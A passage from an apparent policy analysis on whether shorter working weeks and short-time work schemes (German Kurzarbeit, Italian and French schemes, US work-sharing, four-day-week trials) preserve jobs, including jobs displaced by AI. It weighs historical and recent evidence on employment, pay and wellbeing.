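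The 2025 deal at the steelmaker Thyssenkrupp is a closer parallel with lasting job loss, because the company faces a long decline in demand for its steel. The deal cut the week to 32.5 hours and reduced pay, but the company still plans to eliminate or outsource about 11,000 of its 27,000 steel jobs by 2030. The shorter week helps it avoid compulsory dismissals while the workforce shrinks. Saving all 11,000 jobs through shorter hours alone would have required cutting everyone's week by about 40 percent.

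### The United States in 1933

American employers shared out work on a far larger scale during the Great Depression. President Herbert Hoover pressed companies to shorten the working week instead of dismissing people, and many did. In December 1930 US Steel was running at 38 percent of capacity but had as many employees as a year earlier, because it had cut the average week from 46.2 hours to 34.4. Neumann, Taylor and Fishback (2013) calculate in *Fluctuations in Weekly Hours and Total Hours Worked* that total hours in manufacturing fell by half between June 1930 and June 1932, while employment fell by a third, from 7.56 million to 5.1 million. If the average week had stayed at 44.5 hours, the work available in 1932 would have employed only about 3.8 million people.

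Some of that would have happened without Hoover, since employers usually cut hours when orders fall. The effect of policy is easier to see in the President's Reemployment Agreement, which Franklin Roosevelt launched in the summer of 1933. Companies that signed it promised a maximum 35-hour week and a minimum wage of 40 cents an hour. They could then display a Blue Eagle, and the government urged consumers to shop only where they saw one. Nearly nine out of ten establishments signed within a couple of months, according to AEA's *Origins of the 40-hour workweek* (2024).

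Fishback, Vickers and Ziebarth (2024), in *Labor Market Effects of Workweek Restrictions*, estimate that employment rose by about 24 percent in the first month. They compared how many jobs disappeared at establishments with workweeks above the new limit with how many appeared at establishments just below it. The average factory week had been 42.9 hours shortly before, and doing the same work in 35-hour weeks takes about 23 percent more people, so the estimate is close to complete work-sharing. It is an upper bound because establishments that already had short weeks may have lost workers or business to the others.

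Taylor (2011), in *Work-sharing During the Great Depression*, separates the effect of the shorter week from that of the rise in hourly pay. Shorter hours created nearly 2.5 million jobs in about four months, but the pay rules offset close to half of that gain. Because both effects come from the same programme in the same months, they are unusually direct evidence of how many jobs are lost by protecting pay. Weekly pay still fell, despite the higher hourly rates. Fishback and colleagues find that hourly earnings grew 9.4 percent faster in industries that had worked long weeks. At that rate, a worker whose week was cut from 42.9 hours to 35 earned about 11 percent less a week.

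The gains lasted through October and then faded. Taylor attributes most of the loss to the industry codes that replaced the agreement, which let companies behave like cartels. Many companies were also ignoring the 35-hour limit within months. The episode shows that a government can spread work quickly in an emergency, but it gives little evidence of how long the extra jobs would have lasted under a stable law.

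### Pay, demand or choice?

The cases differ in several ways at once. The table also includes Quebec, which lowered its standard week from 44 hours to 40 between 1997 and 2000 and let weekly pay fall.

| Case | Weekly pay | Who decided | Demand for labour | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal, 1996 law | Kept | Government | Growing | Down about 2% |
| Portugal, earlier agreements | Kept | Unions and employers | Mixed | No clear change |
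| West Germany, 1984–94 | Kept | Unions and employers | Mixed | Small gain at first, possibly a loss overall |
| Quebec, 1997–2000 | Fell | Government | Growing | No gain |
| Volkswagen, 1994 | Fell | Company and union | Slump in car sales | Mass dismissals avoided |
| United States, 1933 | Fell | Government, with employers' consent | Depression | Large gain, which faded |

Lower weekly pay may be necessary for large job gains from a shorter week, but it doesn't guarantee them. Taylor's estimate from 1933 and the Portuguese results both suggest that a shorter week creates fewer jobs when it raises the hourly cost of labour. But Asai and colleagues report that Mikal Skuterud found no increase in employment in Quebec, even though employers there did not have to pay more per hour.

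Differences in demand may explain why Quebec did so much worse than the United States did in 1933. More than a fifth of American workers were unemployed, so a factory that needed more people could find experienced ones at once. Volkswagen was trying to keep its existing staff, so it did not need to hire. But high unemployment does not guarantee that shorter hours will create jobs. France's unemployment rate was 11.9 percent before the 35-hour week, and the reform still created no jobs overall.

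It is harder to tell whether voluntary cuts in hours protect jobs better than cuts required by law. The Portuguese agreements raised hourly pay without a clear loss of jobs, but they shortened the week by less than half as much as the law did. Scaled down in proportion, the law's 2 percent job loss would be 0.9 percent, close to the 0.7 percent estimated for the agreements. The agreements may therefore appear to have protected jobs better only because they cut hours less.

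The agreements seem to have been better for productivity. Sales per hour rose by almost as much as under the law, though hours fell by less than half as much, and total sales held up. Asai and colleagues think that unions and employers probably agreed to shorter hours first where they were cheapest to introduce. If so, a government can't get the same result by imposing the agreements' terms on everyone else. Bargaining isn't a safeguard either, given what happened in West Germany.

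The most consistent pattern is that employment held up where hourly labour costs rose no faster than productivity, as under the Portuguese agreements, or where the state covered much of the difference, as in France. Employment fell where costs rose faster, as under the Portuguese law. Lower weekly pay is one way to keep costs down, and it helps most when there is a shortage of work. Nobody has tried a permanent national cut in hours with lower weekly pay during a lasting fall in demand for labour, which supporters of a shorter week expect AI to cause.

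### Reforms under way

Several countries in Latin America are now shortening the week by law, mainly to give people more free time. Colombia has gone furthest, cutting the week from 48 hours to 42 in four steps between July 2023 and July 2026. The cut came without a reduction in pay, which raises hourly pay by 14 percent on paper. Researchers could have a full year of data on the 42-hour week by late 2027, but they will have to separate its effects from those of a 2025 labour law that made evening and Sunday work more expensive.

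Chile cut its legal workweek from 45 hours to 44 in 2024 and 42 in 2026, and will cut it to 40 in 2028. Employers can now average hours over a month, which should make the change easier for them but harder for researchers to measure. *Technical Analysis of a Legal Reduction of the Workday* (2020), by Chile's official productivity commission (CNEP), predicted that going from 45 hours to 40 would reduce wages, employment and economic growth. Tejada and Villena-Roldán's model predicts more self-employment and fewer formal jobs. Results from the 2026 cut, which would help test these forecasts, could appear in 2027 or 2028, but the whole reform probably can't be judged until about 2030.

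Mexico has adopted the largest cut, from 48 hours a week to 40, which Carry and colleagues list among recent reforms. The week will shrink by two hours each January from 2027 to 2030, so the first useful estimates are unlikely before 2028. If weekly pay stays the same, hourly pay will rise by 20 percent by 2030, more than three times the increase that Asai and colleagues measured in Portugal. More than half of Mexico's workers have informal jobs, which the law does not reach in practice, so researchers should watch for workers leaving formal jobs, as they did in Chile, as well as for dismissals.

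Brazil is still considering a cut, so evidence from there is further off. Evidence from Spain will not come soon either. In September 2025, the lower house of its parliament voted 178 to 170 to reject a government bill that would have cut the standard week from 40 hours to 37.5 at full pay.

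## Can German short-time work protect jobs from a lasting change?

Under short-time work (Kurzarbeit), pay falls along with hours, so employers don't have to pay a full weekly wage for less work, which was the main difficulty in Portugal and France. The scheme has a good record in recessions, but German law allows it only when a company expects the work to come back.

### Who qualifies and what it pays

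A company can claim if economic conditions or an unavoidable event, such as a flood, leave it with too little work. At least a third of its staff must each lose more than 10 percent of their gross pay in the month of the claim. The company must first try to avoid cutting hours, for example by having staff take saved overtime as time off. Under the *Merkblatt Kurzarbeitergeld (Merkblatt 8a)* (2026), a leaflet for employers from the federal employment agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit), automation counts as an economic cause if wider economic developments brought it about. A company that reorganises purely for its own reasons does not qualify.

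The benefit is 60 percent of lost net pay, or 67 percent for workers with a child. The employer pays it out with the wages and claims it back from the agency. To calculate net pay, the agency deducts income tax and a flat 20 percent for social insurance. The table uses the example of a childless worker on €3,000 a month who goes down to half hours. It assumes income tax of €280 on the full salary and none on half of it.

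| Per month | Full hours | Half hours on short-time work |
|---|---|---|
| Gross pay | €3,000 | €1,500 |
| Net pay | €2,120 | €1,200 |
| Benefit (60% of the €920 difference) | None | €552 |
| Worker's total income | €2,120 | €1,752 |
| Employer's cost | About €3,630 | About €2,300 |

The worker keeps 83 percent of their take-home pay for half the work. The employer's cost falls by less than half, because the employer alone pays the health, long-term care and pension contributions on 80 percent of the lost wages. These come to €480 a month at a combined rate of about 40 percent. Each hour of work costs the employer about 26 percent more than before, which is close to the increase from cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 at full pay. But the employer saves about €1,300 a month on a worker it has too little work for, and in 2009 and 2020 the government paid some of the contributions.

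The benefit normally lasts up to 12 months. The government can extend this to 24 months when the whole labour market is in exceptional difficulty, and the *Vierte Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025) did so until 31 December 2026 at the latest. The money comes from unemployment insurance, to which employers and workers each contribute 1.3 percent of pay, according to the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Kurzarbeitergeld als versicherungsfremde Leistung?*, 2026).

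The rule that matters most for AI is that the loss of work must be temporary. Full-time work has to be reasonably likely to resume in the foreseeable future, and this must remain true for as long as the company claims the benefit. A company normally loses the benefit as soon as it decides to close a plant.

Suppose AI takes over 800 of the claims office's 4,000 weekly hours and the manager puts all 100 people on 32 hours. Everyone loses a fifth of their pay, so the office meets the minimum for lost pay, and the agency might accept automation as the cause. But the office would need 25 percent more claims to bring everyone back to 40 hours. The application fails unless the manager can show that those claims are likely to arrive soon.

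### How short-time work won its reputation

German output fell by about 5 percent in 2009, but employment barely changed. About 1.5 million people were on short-time work that May, and other countries came to see the scheme as a model. In April 2020 the number reached nearly six million, about one employee in six. *Short-Time Work Extensions* (Brinkmann, Jäger and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the scheme cost €22.1 billion in 2020.

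Far fewer people are on short-time work now. Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Arbeitsmarkt im Oktober 2026* (2026) gives a provisional figure of 98,000 for August 2026, about 66,000 fewer than a year earlier. Unemployment, meanwhile, was 2.94 million in November, 51,000 higher than a year earlier, according to Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Arbeitsmarkt im November 2026* (2026). Fewer employers may now expect lost orders to return, though Germany's slight economic recovery could also have reduced short-time work.

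Short-time work probably gets too much credit for saving German jobs in 2009. In *What Explains the German Labor Market Miracle in the Great Recession?* (2011), Michael Burda and Jennifer Hunt found that German employers had hired unusually few people in the preceding boom, partly because they doubted it would last, and so had fewer to dismiss. This accounted for about 40 percent of the expected job losses that didn't happen. Slow wage growth may explain another 20 percent. Many companies also had working-time accounts, in which staff save up overtime and take it as time off later. Running down these accounts let employers cut hours with less use of short-time work.

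*Does Short-Time Work Save Jobs?* (2016), by Almut Balleer and three colleagues, is more favourable to the scheme, but only to one part of it. When orders fall, more companies meet the existing conditions, so use of the scheme rises automatically. They found that this automatic part saved jobs at a reasonable cost. Governments also loosen the rules during a crisis, for instance by extending the benefit, but these discretionary changes saved no jobs. A likely reason is that looser rules attract companies that would have kept their staff anyway.

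### When the benefit runs out

Brinkmann and colleagues had much better data for testing extensions. They linked monthly records of every German workplace on short-time work since 2009 to the social security records of its staff, which show whether workers who leave move to another employer or become unemployed.

They first compared workplaces that used the benefit for as long as the rules allowed with those that stopped earlier. *Transformation angehen statt Kurzarbeit verlängern* (Fitzenberger, Kagerl and Wolter, 2026), a statement from the employment agency's research institute, IAB, reports that only about 6 percent of companies used the benefit for the full period allowed between 2009 and 2018. Both groups were losing about half a percent of their staff each month while on the scheme. Afterwards, employment stabilised at the workplaces that had stopped early but fell faster at those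 where the benefit had run out.

Most of the extra workers who left went straight to another job. The chance of becoming unemployed rose by less than 0.4 percentage points, and it stayed flat even in the third of local labour markets with the highest unemployment. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that short-time work mainly delayed people's moves to other employers.

A supporter could interpret the same result as a success. Perhaps people used their time on the scheme to look for another job and moved once they had found one. If so, a shorter benefit would have left more of them unemployed. The comparison by itself is also weak evidence, because companies that need the benefit for the full period are probably in worse trouble than those that don't.

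### The 2012 extension

An unexpected decision in 2012 provides a better test, because companies could not have chosen their starting month with it in mind. Companies could then claim short-time work benefit for at most six months. The labour minister, Ursula von der Leyen, was still rejecting an extension on 25 November, but on 7 December she doubled the maximum to twelve months, including for companies already on the scheme. A company that had started in July could claim for another six months, while one that had started in May had already used up its benefit.

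Brinkmann and colleagues compared companies on either side of the cutoff, using companies that started short-time work in 2011 to adjust for seasonal differences. A year after a company started short-time work, its staff were 2.8 percentage points more likely to still work there if it qualified for the extension, but the margin of error is about 6 points either way. They were only 0.3 points less likely to be out of work. If the extension did keep people at their companies, nearly all of them would otherwise have been working elsewhere.

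Brinkmann and colleagues call the effect on overall employment a precisely estimated zero, which is a little strong. The margin of error for being out of work is about 2 percentage points either way, so the extension could have kept one or two workers in a hundred out of unemployment. But there is no sign of an effect large enough to justify doubling the length of the benefit, and the result counts against the idea that people needed the extra six months to find another job.

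Companies without the extension kept their staff by paying them less. Over four years, their workers' wages grew up to 5.9 percentage points less than wages at companies that got the extension. Average pay at companies on the scheme rose about 11 percent in that time, so most of the difference came from smaller raises, and few people took a pay cut. Workers who soon moved to another employer avoided the loss. The extension therefore acted mostly as a wage subsidy, paying for raises that workers would otherwise have given up to keep their jobs.

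Brinkmann and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they grouped companies by industry, region and size. Employment was 8.6 percent higher where wages were 10 percent lower. Smaller companies, which fell outside the main sample because they had no published accounts, were more likely to lose jobs without the extension and less likely to adjust pay. Companies with plenty of cash held back wages less.

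The German result may therefore not apply where pay can't adjust. In a simple model that Brinkmann and colleagues use, extending the benefit raises employment by about 1 percentage point if every company can renegotiate pay, and by almost 10 points if one company in twenty can't. The numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that an extension would raise employment more among minimum-wage workers, or under a law like the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act that forbids employers to reduce weekly pay.

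The test also took place in a mild slowdown. Germany recovered quickly after 2012 and then had a long jobs boom, and Fitzenberger and colleagues accept that this makes the result somewhat less applicable to a more serious crisis. The test compares a long benefit with a short one, so it doesn't show what would happen in a country without short-time work.

### Italy and France

Italy's short-time work scheme lets researchers compare companies that could use it with those that could not. Eligibility depends on having more than 15 employees and on an administrative code based on rules from the 1970s, so one of two similar companies in the same narrow industry can qualify while the other does not. Giupponi and Landais (2022), in *Subsidizing Labor Hoarding in Recessions*, used these differences to study the years after the 2008 financial crisis.

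Short-time work cut hours per employee by about 40 percent and increased the number of employees by a similar proportion, compared with what would have happened without it. It did not change hourly pay. This is close to complete work-sharing and far better than any law on the standard week achieved. The terms were also far more generous to employers, since the state replaced about 80 percent of lost earnings, up to a cap, and charged the company only 3 to 4.5 percent of the subsidy.

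The benefit to workers faded because the slump lasted. Companies whose productivity was in the bottom quarter before the crisis were almost four times as likely to use the scheme as those in the top quarter, and many were not viable at their old size. Three years later, workers who had been on short-time work at low-productivity companies had the same employment and earnings as workers whom similar companies had laid off. At high-productivity companies, workers who had been on the scheme did better than those who had lost their jobs.

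Short-time work also hurt companies outside the scheme, which hired less and grew more slowly in areas where more people were on it. Productivity in those areas suffered too. Giupponi and Landais calculate that without the scheme, Italian unemployment would have been almost 2 percentage points higher during the recession, but productivity would have been about 2 percent higher. Some governments would accept that trade-off for a few years, but it becomes less attractive the longer it lasts, because the jobs the subsidy preserves are increasingly ones that will disappear anyway.

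Pierre Cahuc, Francis Kramarz and Sandra Nevoux studied the same recession in France. Companies there were more likely to apply for short-time work if others nearby had used it before the recession, presumably because managers had heard about it from their neighbours. The researchers used this pattern to avoid simply comparing struggling companies with healthy ones. Short-time work saved jobs at low cost in companies whose revenue had fallen sharply. Companies with smaller losses cut hours and took the subsidy, but saved no jobs because they would have kept their staff anyway. A Swiss study by Daniel Kopp and Michael Siegenthaler compared successful applicants with rejected ones and also found that short-time work protected employment.

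These results conflict with the German ones less than they seem to. The French, Italian and Swiss studies measure the effect of having the subsidy, while Brinkmann and colleagues measure the effect of extending it. The first few months of subsidy may save jobs at companies in serious trouble, while later months mostly don't. Wage-setting also matters, since German companies have more freedom to negotiate pay than Italian ones.

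### Temporary and permanent falls in demand

Suppose the claims office loses a fifth of its work for six months because an insurer has postponed a contract. If all 100 people go down to 32 hours, together they lose $20,000 a week in pay. At the German rate of 60 percent, and ignoring tax, the benefit costs $12,000 a week. If the office instead dismisses 20 people, they also lose $20,000 a week, and the public cost is at first the same, because German unemployment benefit uses the same 60 percent rate.

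When the contract arrives, an office that dismissed 20 assessors has to find and train replacements. This costs $400,000 at the $20,000 per replacement assumed earlier. Short-time work avoids this expense and keeps the assessors from spending months without a job.

If AI has taken over the work permanently, the office will never need those replacements, so there is nothing to save. Short-time benefit also becomes more expensive than unemployment benefit, because dismissed workers stop drawing benefit as they find jobs, while all 100 people on 32 hours keep drawing theirs and have little reason to leave. When the benefit ends after a year or two, the manager dismisses about as many people as they would have at the start.

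When the German government proposed keeping the 24-month maximum for short-time work through 2026, it warned that without the extension trained workers would become unemployed and companies would have to recruit and train new ones once the work returned. Fitzenberger and colleagues replied that the government was assuming the work would return. They attribute much of German industry's weakness to high energy costs and stronger Chinese competition, both of which could last. Their institute expected industrial employment to fall by 132,000 in 2025 and 74,000 in 2026. They fear that longer short-time work will keep unviable companies going and prevent skilled people from moving to employers who need them.

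The employers' federation BDA (2025) also argues that short-time work is unsuitable for structural problems and only prolongs the standstill. Its opposition is telling because its members receive the help, although they also pay half the insurance contributions that fund it.

AI displacement is mostly a permanent loss of particular tasks, but lower prices may still bring the claims office enough new business to put everyone back on 40 hours. Short-time work would then be a sensible way to keep staff until that business arrives. But neither the manager nor the agency can know in advance whether it will come. A time limit at least stops the subsidy from continuing indefinitely if it doesn't.

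The case against subsidising shorter hours is also weaker if there are few other jobs to move to. In Germany, most of the people who left when the benefit ended went to another employer. If AI reduced demand for claims assessors everywhere, keeping an assessor on 32 hours would take little labour away from other employers. But the benefit would then be justified for as long as jobs were scarce, and short-time work would become a permanently subsidised shorter week. None of these studies tested that, and a temporary insurance scheme is not designed to pay for it.

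### Buying time to retrain

The best defense of short-time work is that people can use the free hours to prepare for different work. An assessor who goes from 40 hours a week to 32 gains about 370 hours in a 46-week working year, enough for a substantial part-time course. They would keep their job and most of their pay while they studied. Even a subsidy that only delays a dismissal could be worthwhile if the worker leaves with better prospects.

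Few workers have trained while on short-time work. Fitzenberger and colleagues report that in the summer and autumn of 2020, only 5 percent of workers on short-time work and 10 percent of the companies using it used the time for training. From early 2022 to mid-2024, the government refunded part of the social contributions of employers who combined short-time work with training, but again only a small share did.

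The pandemic was an imperfect test of training during short-time work, because courses were hard to run and most people expected to return to their old jobs. The low participation afterwards is harder to explain that way. Employers set hours month by month according to their orders, which makes it difficult to commit staff to a long course. They also have little reason to pay for skills that a worker will take to another company, though a displaced worker may need those skills most.

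The employment agency supported the latest extension but wanted companies to use it more for training, according to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf einer Vierten Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld* (2025). Fitzenberger and colleagues go further and say training could become a condition of the benefit after about six months. They would also charge companies that use the scheme heavily more, either directly or through higher contributions in better times. During the pandemic, France and Spain combined short-time work with training more successfully than Germany did, and Spain also encouraged people to move to other companies. There is no reliable evidence yet on whether these rules helped.

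Germany has a separate benefit for jobs that are not coming back, Transferkurzarbeitergeld. It pays the same 60 or 67 percent but cannot be extended beyond twelve months. The employer must consult the employment agency before deciding to use it. The employer then moves the affected staff into a separate unit, often run by an outside company, and has to suggest vacancies to them and offer training where they lack skills. According to the parliamentary research service, the purpose is to keep people employable in general, not to preserve their jobs at the company.

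This benefit suits permanent displacement much better than ordinary short-time work does. If the claims office will never need 20 of its assessors again, those 20 can start looking for other work at once. But the other 80 still work 40 hours a week, so the benefit makes dismissal less painful without sharing out the remaining work.

Germany introduced Qualifizierungsgeld in April 2024 for workers whose company wants to keep them but needs them to do different work. It replaces 60 or 67 percent of the net pay they lose while training, and the employer pays for the course, which must last more than 120 hours. At least a fifth of the staff, or a tenth in companies with fewer than 250 employees, must need retraining because of structural change. Unlike short-time work, it does not require a shortage of work. The claims office could use it to train ten assessors to hear appeals against the AI's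 decisions, if it expected enough appeals to keep them busy.

Together, these two benefits cover the main situations a company adopting AI might face. But neither creates more work, and both depend on employers being willing to organise training. Experience with ordinary short-time work gives little reason to expect many employers to do this without stronger incentives or an obligation.

### Short-time compensation in the United States

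Many American states have a similar scheme, called short-time compensation or work-sharing, in which a worker receives a share of unemployment benefit equal to the share of hours lost. Suppose someone earns $1,000 a week and would get $500 in unemployment benefit. If their week falls from 40 hours to 32, they receive $800 in wages and $100 in benefit, for a total of $900.

Congress promoted short-time work schemes in 2012 and again in 2020, when 26 states ran one. Giupponi and Landais find that American employers still hardly used them during the pandemic. In April 2020, 15 percent of employees in Germany, 31 percent in Italy and 35 percent in France were on short-time work, while the United States relied almost entirely on ordinary unemployment insurance.

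Low benefits can't explain this. For several months in 2020, the federal government added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, including short-time compensation, so the worker in the example would have received $1,500 a week for 32 hours of work. American employers can dismiss and recall staff more easily than European ones, which probably gives them less reason to apply. Many may also not have known the schemes existed.

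## What do the four-day-week trials show about jobs?

In most recent four-day-week trials, employers chose to shorten the week, without a law or subsidy. The trials provide good evidence that people feel better on shorter hours and weaker evidence that companies can maintain output. They provide very little evidence about the effect on jobs, because nearly all the companies set out to do the same work with the same staff.

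### How a trial runs

In 2018 Andrew Barnes offered everyone at Perpetual Guardian, his New Zealand finance company, a 32-hour week at full pay if they got as much done as before. He and his partner Charlotte Lockhart then founded 4 Day Week Global, a non-profit that began running trials in several countries in 2022. Schor leads the research, and in *The Four-Day Workweek*, published in New Labor Forum, she counts more than 300 organisations and 10,000 employees in the trials.

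*The Results Are In* (Lewis, Stronge and colleagues, 2023) describes the British trial of 2022 in detail. 4 Day Week Global organised the trial with a British campaign group and the research organisation Autonomy. Seventy organisations signed up, but nine never started, mostly because they did not feel ready. The other 61 had two months of workshops, coaching and mentoring, followed by six months on shorter hours. They had to keep staff on full pay and reduce their hours by a "meaningful" amount, which did not have to be a full day.

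Some companies closed on Fridays, while others staggered days off to stay open all week. One restaurant opened for longer hours in summer and shorter hours in winter. A few employers made the day off depend on performance targets and suspended it for teams that missed them.

Managers saved much of the time by making meetings shorter and less frequent. They also cut down on email, set aside quiet hours for concentrated work, and automated reports and some customer service. Staff at a craft brewery timed each step of brewing with their phones to see where they could save minutes. Tradespeople at a housing association planned their materials better and made fewer trips to the supplier.

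The companies reported their revenue, staff numbers, resignations, new hires and days of absence. Schor's team at Boston College surveyed employees directly, so that employers could not see individual answers, and researchers from Cambridge interviewed people at 23 companies. Nobody collected a common measure of productivity, because the companies kept different records. Instead, managers rated the trial's effect on productivity from 0 to 10, with an average of 7.5.

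### Wellbeing and hours

| Trial | Participants | Weekly hours | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland, from 2015 | About 2,500 public employees | 40 to 35 or 36 | Less stress, better work-life balance |
| Britain, 2022 | 61 organisations, about 2,900 workers | 38 to 34 | Burnout down from 2.8 to 2.34 on a five-point scale |
| Portugal, 2023 | 41 companies, over 1,000 workers | Down 13.7% | Share struggling to balance work and personal life down from 50% to 16% |
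| Germany, 2024 | 41 organisations, about 900 workers | Down 3.95 hours | 89 fewer minutes of stress a week than a control group |
| Six countries, 2022–24 | 141 organisations, 2,896 workers | 39 to just over 34 | Burnout down from 2.83 to 2.38 on a five-point scale |

Iceland's trials shortened the week without removing a day. Reykjavík's city government ran one from 2015 to 2019, and the national government started another in 2017. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a 2026 review, reports a comparison group of 354 people. According to *Four-day workweek* (Korte, Gröpper and Thommes, 2026), unions then negotiated new contracts, and by 2021 about 86 percent of the workforce had moved to shorter hours or gained the right to them.

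Portugal's government backed the trial there but did not pay companies to take part. Henley Business School's *Results from Portugal's government-backed 4-day week trial released* reports that working hours fell. Birkbeck's *Portugal's Government-backed 4-day week trial* reports that participants' mental and physical health improved compared with that of workers whose hours had not changed. Four of the 41 companies had gone back to a five-day week by the end of the trial.

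Wen Fan, Schor and two colleagues published the six-country study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2025. It draws on the same series of trials as the British report, so the two are not independent. Soon's *What Did the Four-Day Week Trials Actually Measure?* reports that burnout barely changed among 285 employees in a comparison group. Most of the improvement came through better sleep and a stronger sense of being able to do the job, according to Dolan's *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health* (2025).

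The German researchers also gave participants smartwatches, so their results depend less on self-reports. Participants slept 38 minutes a week more than the control group, according to *4 Day Work Week in Germany*, a page on a job board for shorter-hours employers. That is only five or six minutes a night. There was no strong evidence of fewer sick days.

In all these trials, people gained about half a day a week on average. Some British companies cut hours by less than a day, and some staff kept working on their day off. Fifteen percent of those surveyed worked longer than before. *German firms tested 4-day workweek* (Wrede, 2024) reports that only about a third of the companies in Germany cut a full day and about half cut hours by less than 10 percent. Around two-fifths of the Portuguese companies chose a nine-day fortnight.

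Cutting the work week from 38 hours to 34 without losing output requires 12 percent more output per hour, less than half the 25 percent needed to go from 40 hours to 32. The cut in the trials is therefore closer in size to France's move to a 35-hour week than to the move to 32 hours that most campaigners want. Companies in France that had to cut four hours did not fully make up for the lost time.

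### Revenue and turnover

The campaign page *4 day week UK pilot programme* advertises a 35 percent rise in revenue. That figure comes from 24 of the 61 organisations and compares the trial with an earlier six months, usually the second half of 2021, when many businesses were still recovering from the pandemic. At 23 other organisations, revenue rose by 1.4 percent between the start and end of the trial. British consumer prices rose by about 4 percent over those months, so revenue probably fell slightly after inflation.

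Financial evidence from the other trials is thinner. Only 12 German organisations supplied figures, which showed no significant change in revenue or profit. The Portuguese coordinators did not collect financial data directly, but most managers told them that revenue and profit had risen, according to Xataka On's *The Results of Portugal's Four-Day Workweek Make One Thing Clear*. Revenue is also a poor measure of output over six months, since a consultancy may still be billing for contracts it signed before the trial.

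Resignations in the British trial fell from 2 to 0.8 per hundred employees, and days of absence fell from 2 a month to 0.7. Lewis and colleagues write in their summary that the number of people leaving "decreased significantly", but they report in the main text that neither change was statistically significant. A fall in resignations is still plausible, because 96 percent of the staff surveyed preferred a four-day week and few other employers offered one.

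### How far to trust the results

Companies volunteer for these trials, and those that expect to find wasted time have the most reason to join. Korte and colleagues doubt that a typical company wastes that much time, because competition should have driven such a company out of business. Schor replies that wasted time is widespread, at least in offices, but she agrees that her sample is unrepresentative. About 60 percent of the organisations have 25 or fewer employees, most staff are on salaries, and only a quarter lack a degree. She also thinks that humane managers are over-represented.

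Schor finds less room to cut hours without losing output in manufacturing, where global competition has already removed much of the slack. Eurofound's *Comparative analysis of the reduction in working time* (2026), which reviews European schemes up to February 2024, also lists limits in some sectors among the main challenges.

Staff have an interest in a good result, since they may lose the day off if the trial fails. Some also drop out of the surveys. In Britain, 1,967 people completed the first survey, and 70 percent of them completed the last. If people struggling with a heavier workload were less likely to complete the last survey, the reported average improvement is too large.

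The referees for *Nature Human Behaviour* raised many of the same problems. Their reports on *Work time reduction via a four-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being* (Fan, 2025) show that the journal rejected the first version in March 2024, when it had no control group, and reconsidered after an appeal. One referee thought it "almost impossible" to attribute the changes solely to the shorter week, and asked whether companies had hired extra people to cover the lost hours, which the first version did not make clear.

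The published study has a control group from 12 companies, but it did not randomly assign companies to groups. According to Soon, Fan and colleagues say they probably overestimate the effect. Random assignment is possible in principle, and Korte and colleagues cite a 2018 Swedish trial of shorter hours that used it.

Fan and colleagues found that people whose hours fell by eight or more a week improved the most, Gizmodo reports. This dose-response pattern is harder to explain by general enthusiasm for the trial, which everyone in a company might share. But people were not randomly assigned bigger or smaller cuts. Staff in an overloaded team may both keep working on Fridays and feel worse for reasons unrelated to their hours.

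Schor reports that the gains in wellbeing were still there after 12 and 24 months, which counts against the idea that people were only enjoying a novelty. She had expected staff to work much harder to finish in four days, but found only a small and inconsistent increase in the pace of work. The evidence that shorter hours reduce burnout in this kind of company is fairly convincing, though the true effect is probably smaller than the published one.

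### Companies that stopped

When the British trial ended, 56 of the 61 organisations (92 percent) were continuing with the four-day week. Autonomy's *Making It Stick* (2024) reports that at least 54 still were a year later, and at least 31 had made it permanent. The Independent's *Four-day week pilot hailed a success* (2025) reports that a second British trial ended in 2025 with all 17 companies keeping shorter hours. Schor finds that fewer than 10 percent of companies across all the trials she follows return to five days within a year.

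Korte and colleagues are much less positive about what happened later, but their British figure is unreliable. They say in one place that 41 percent of companies were still on a four-day week, and in another that 41 percent had abandoned it. Of the 46 companies listed in their appendix, 17 were still on four days, 11 were not, and they could not tell for the other 18. The share still on four days could therefore be from 37 to 76 percent. Most of the evidence is job advertisements, and they count one company as having stopped although its advertisement offered a four-day week.

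The German follow-up is more informative because the researchers asked the companies. In February 2026, two years after the trial began, 28 of the 40 organisations that responded still had some form of reduced hours, and just under half had kept a four-day week. The drop-out rate of 30 percent over two years is much higher than Schor's figure for one year.

Some failures seem to result from poor preparation. Warwick's *How AI can support the four-day work week* reports that the British web-hosting company Krystal ended its trial after a customer service backlog built up. At Safeguard Global, some employees worked longer days from Monday to Thursday and burned out, and others secretly worked on Fridays. Fortune's *Safeguard Global's four-day workweek looked like a win* (2026) reports that the company then dropped its compulsory four-day week. Its founder, Bjorn Reynolds, describes the experience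 in *I tried a 4-day workweek at my company and it failed* (2026).

Four4ALL, a new European project led by the University of Salford, has €3.4 million from the European Union to study the four-day week. Seminal's *Could a four-day week work for everyone?* describes its combined dataset of about 390 small and medium-sized companies and 12,000 workers, which the project says is the world's largest on the subject. The researchers will add case studies of long-term adopters, failed experiments, a multinational manufacturer and a union campaign, and will examine workplace safety. This should help show where shorter hours work and how long they last. But more data from earlier pilots can't remove the bias from self-selection, and the published plans do not include a test of whether shorter hours prevent layoffs.

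### Why a successful trial creates no jobs

The number of employees fell by 1.3 percent during the trial at the 34 British organisations that supplied figures. New hires fell from 3.4 to 2.4 per hundred employees, though this drop could be due to chance. Only two of the organisations that the Cambridge researchers interviewed hired extra people to make the shorter week work. In Iceland, too, the aim was to see whether people could finish their work in less time without new recruits, according to Familienportal.NRW's *Four-day week*.

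A company that keeps its output constant with the same staff has no vacancies to fill, so none of this is a failure by the trials' own standards. Lower turnover also means fewer openings, but it probably has little effect on total employment, because most people who stayed would otherwise have taken a job elsewhere.

Organisations that can't save time are more likely to create jobs when they shorten the working week. Schor describes care providers, restaurants and charities that give overworked staff more time off without asking them to do more in four days. She says these employers benefit from better service and fewer resignations. A care home still has to look after its residents on the fifth day, so it may need to hire. Trials in workplaces like these would reveal more about work-sharing than trials in marketing agencies, where staff can save time by cancelling meetings.

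Supporters could reply that they are worried about layoffs, not vacancies. The trial companies found ways to save time and gave their staff that time off, when they could have dismissed people instead.

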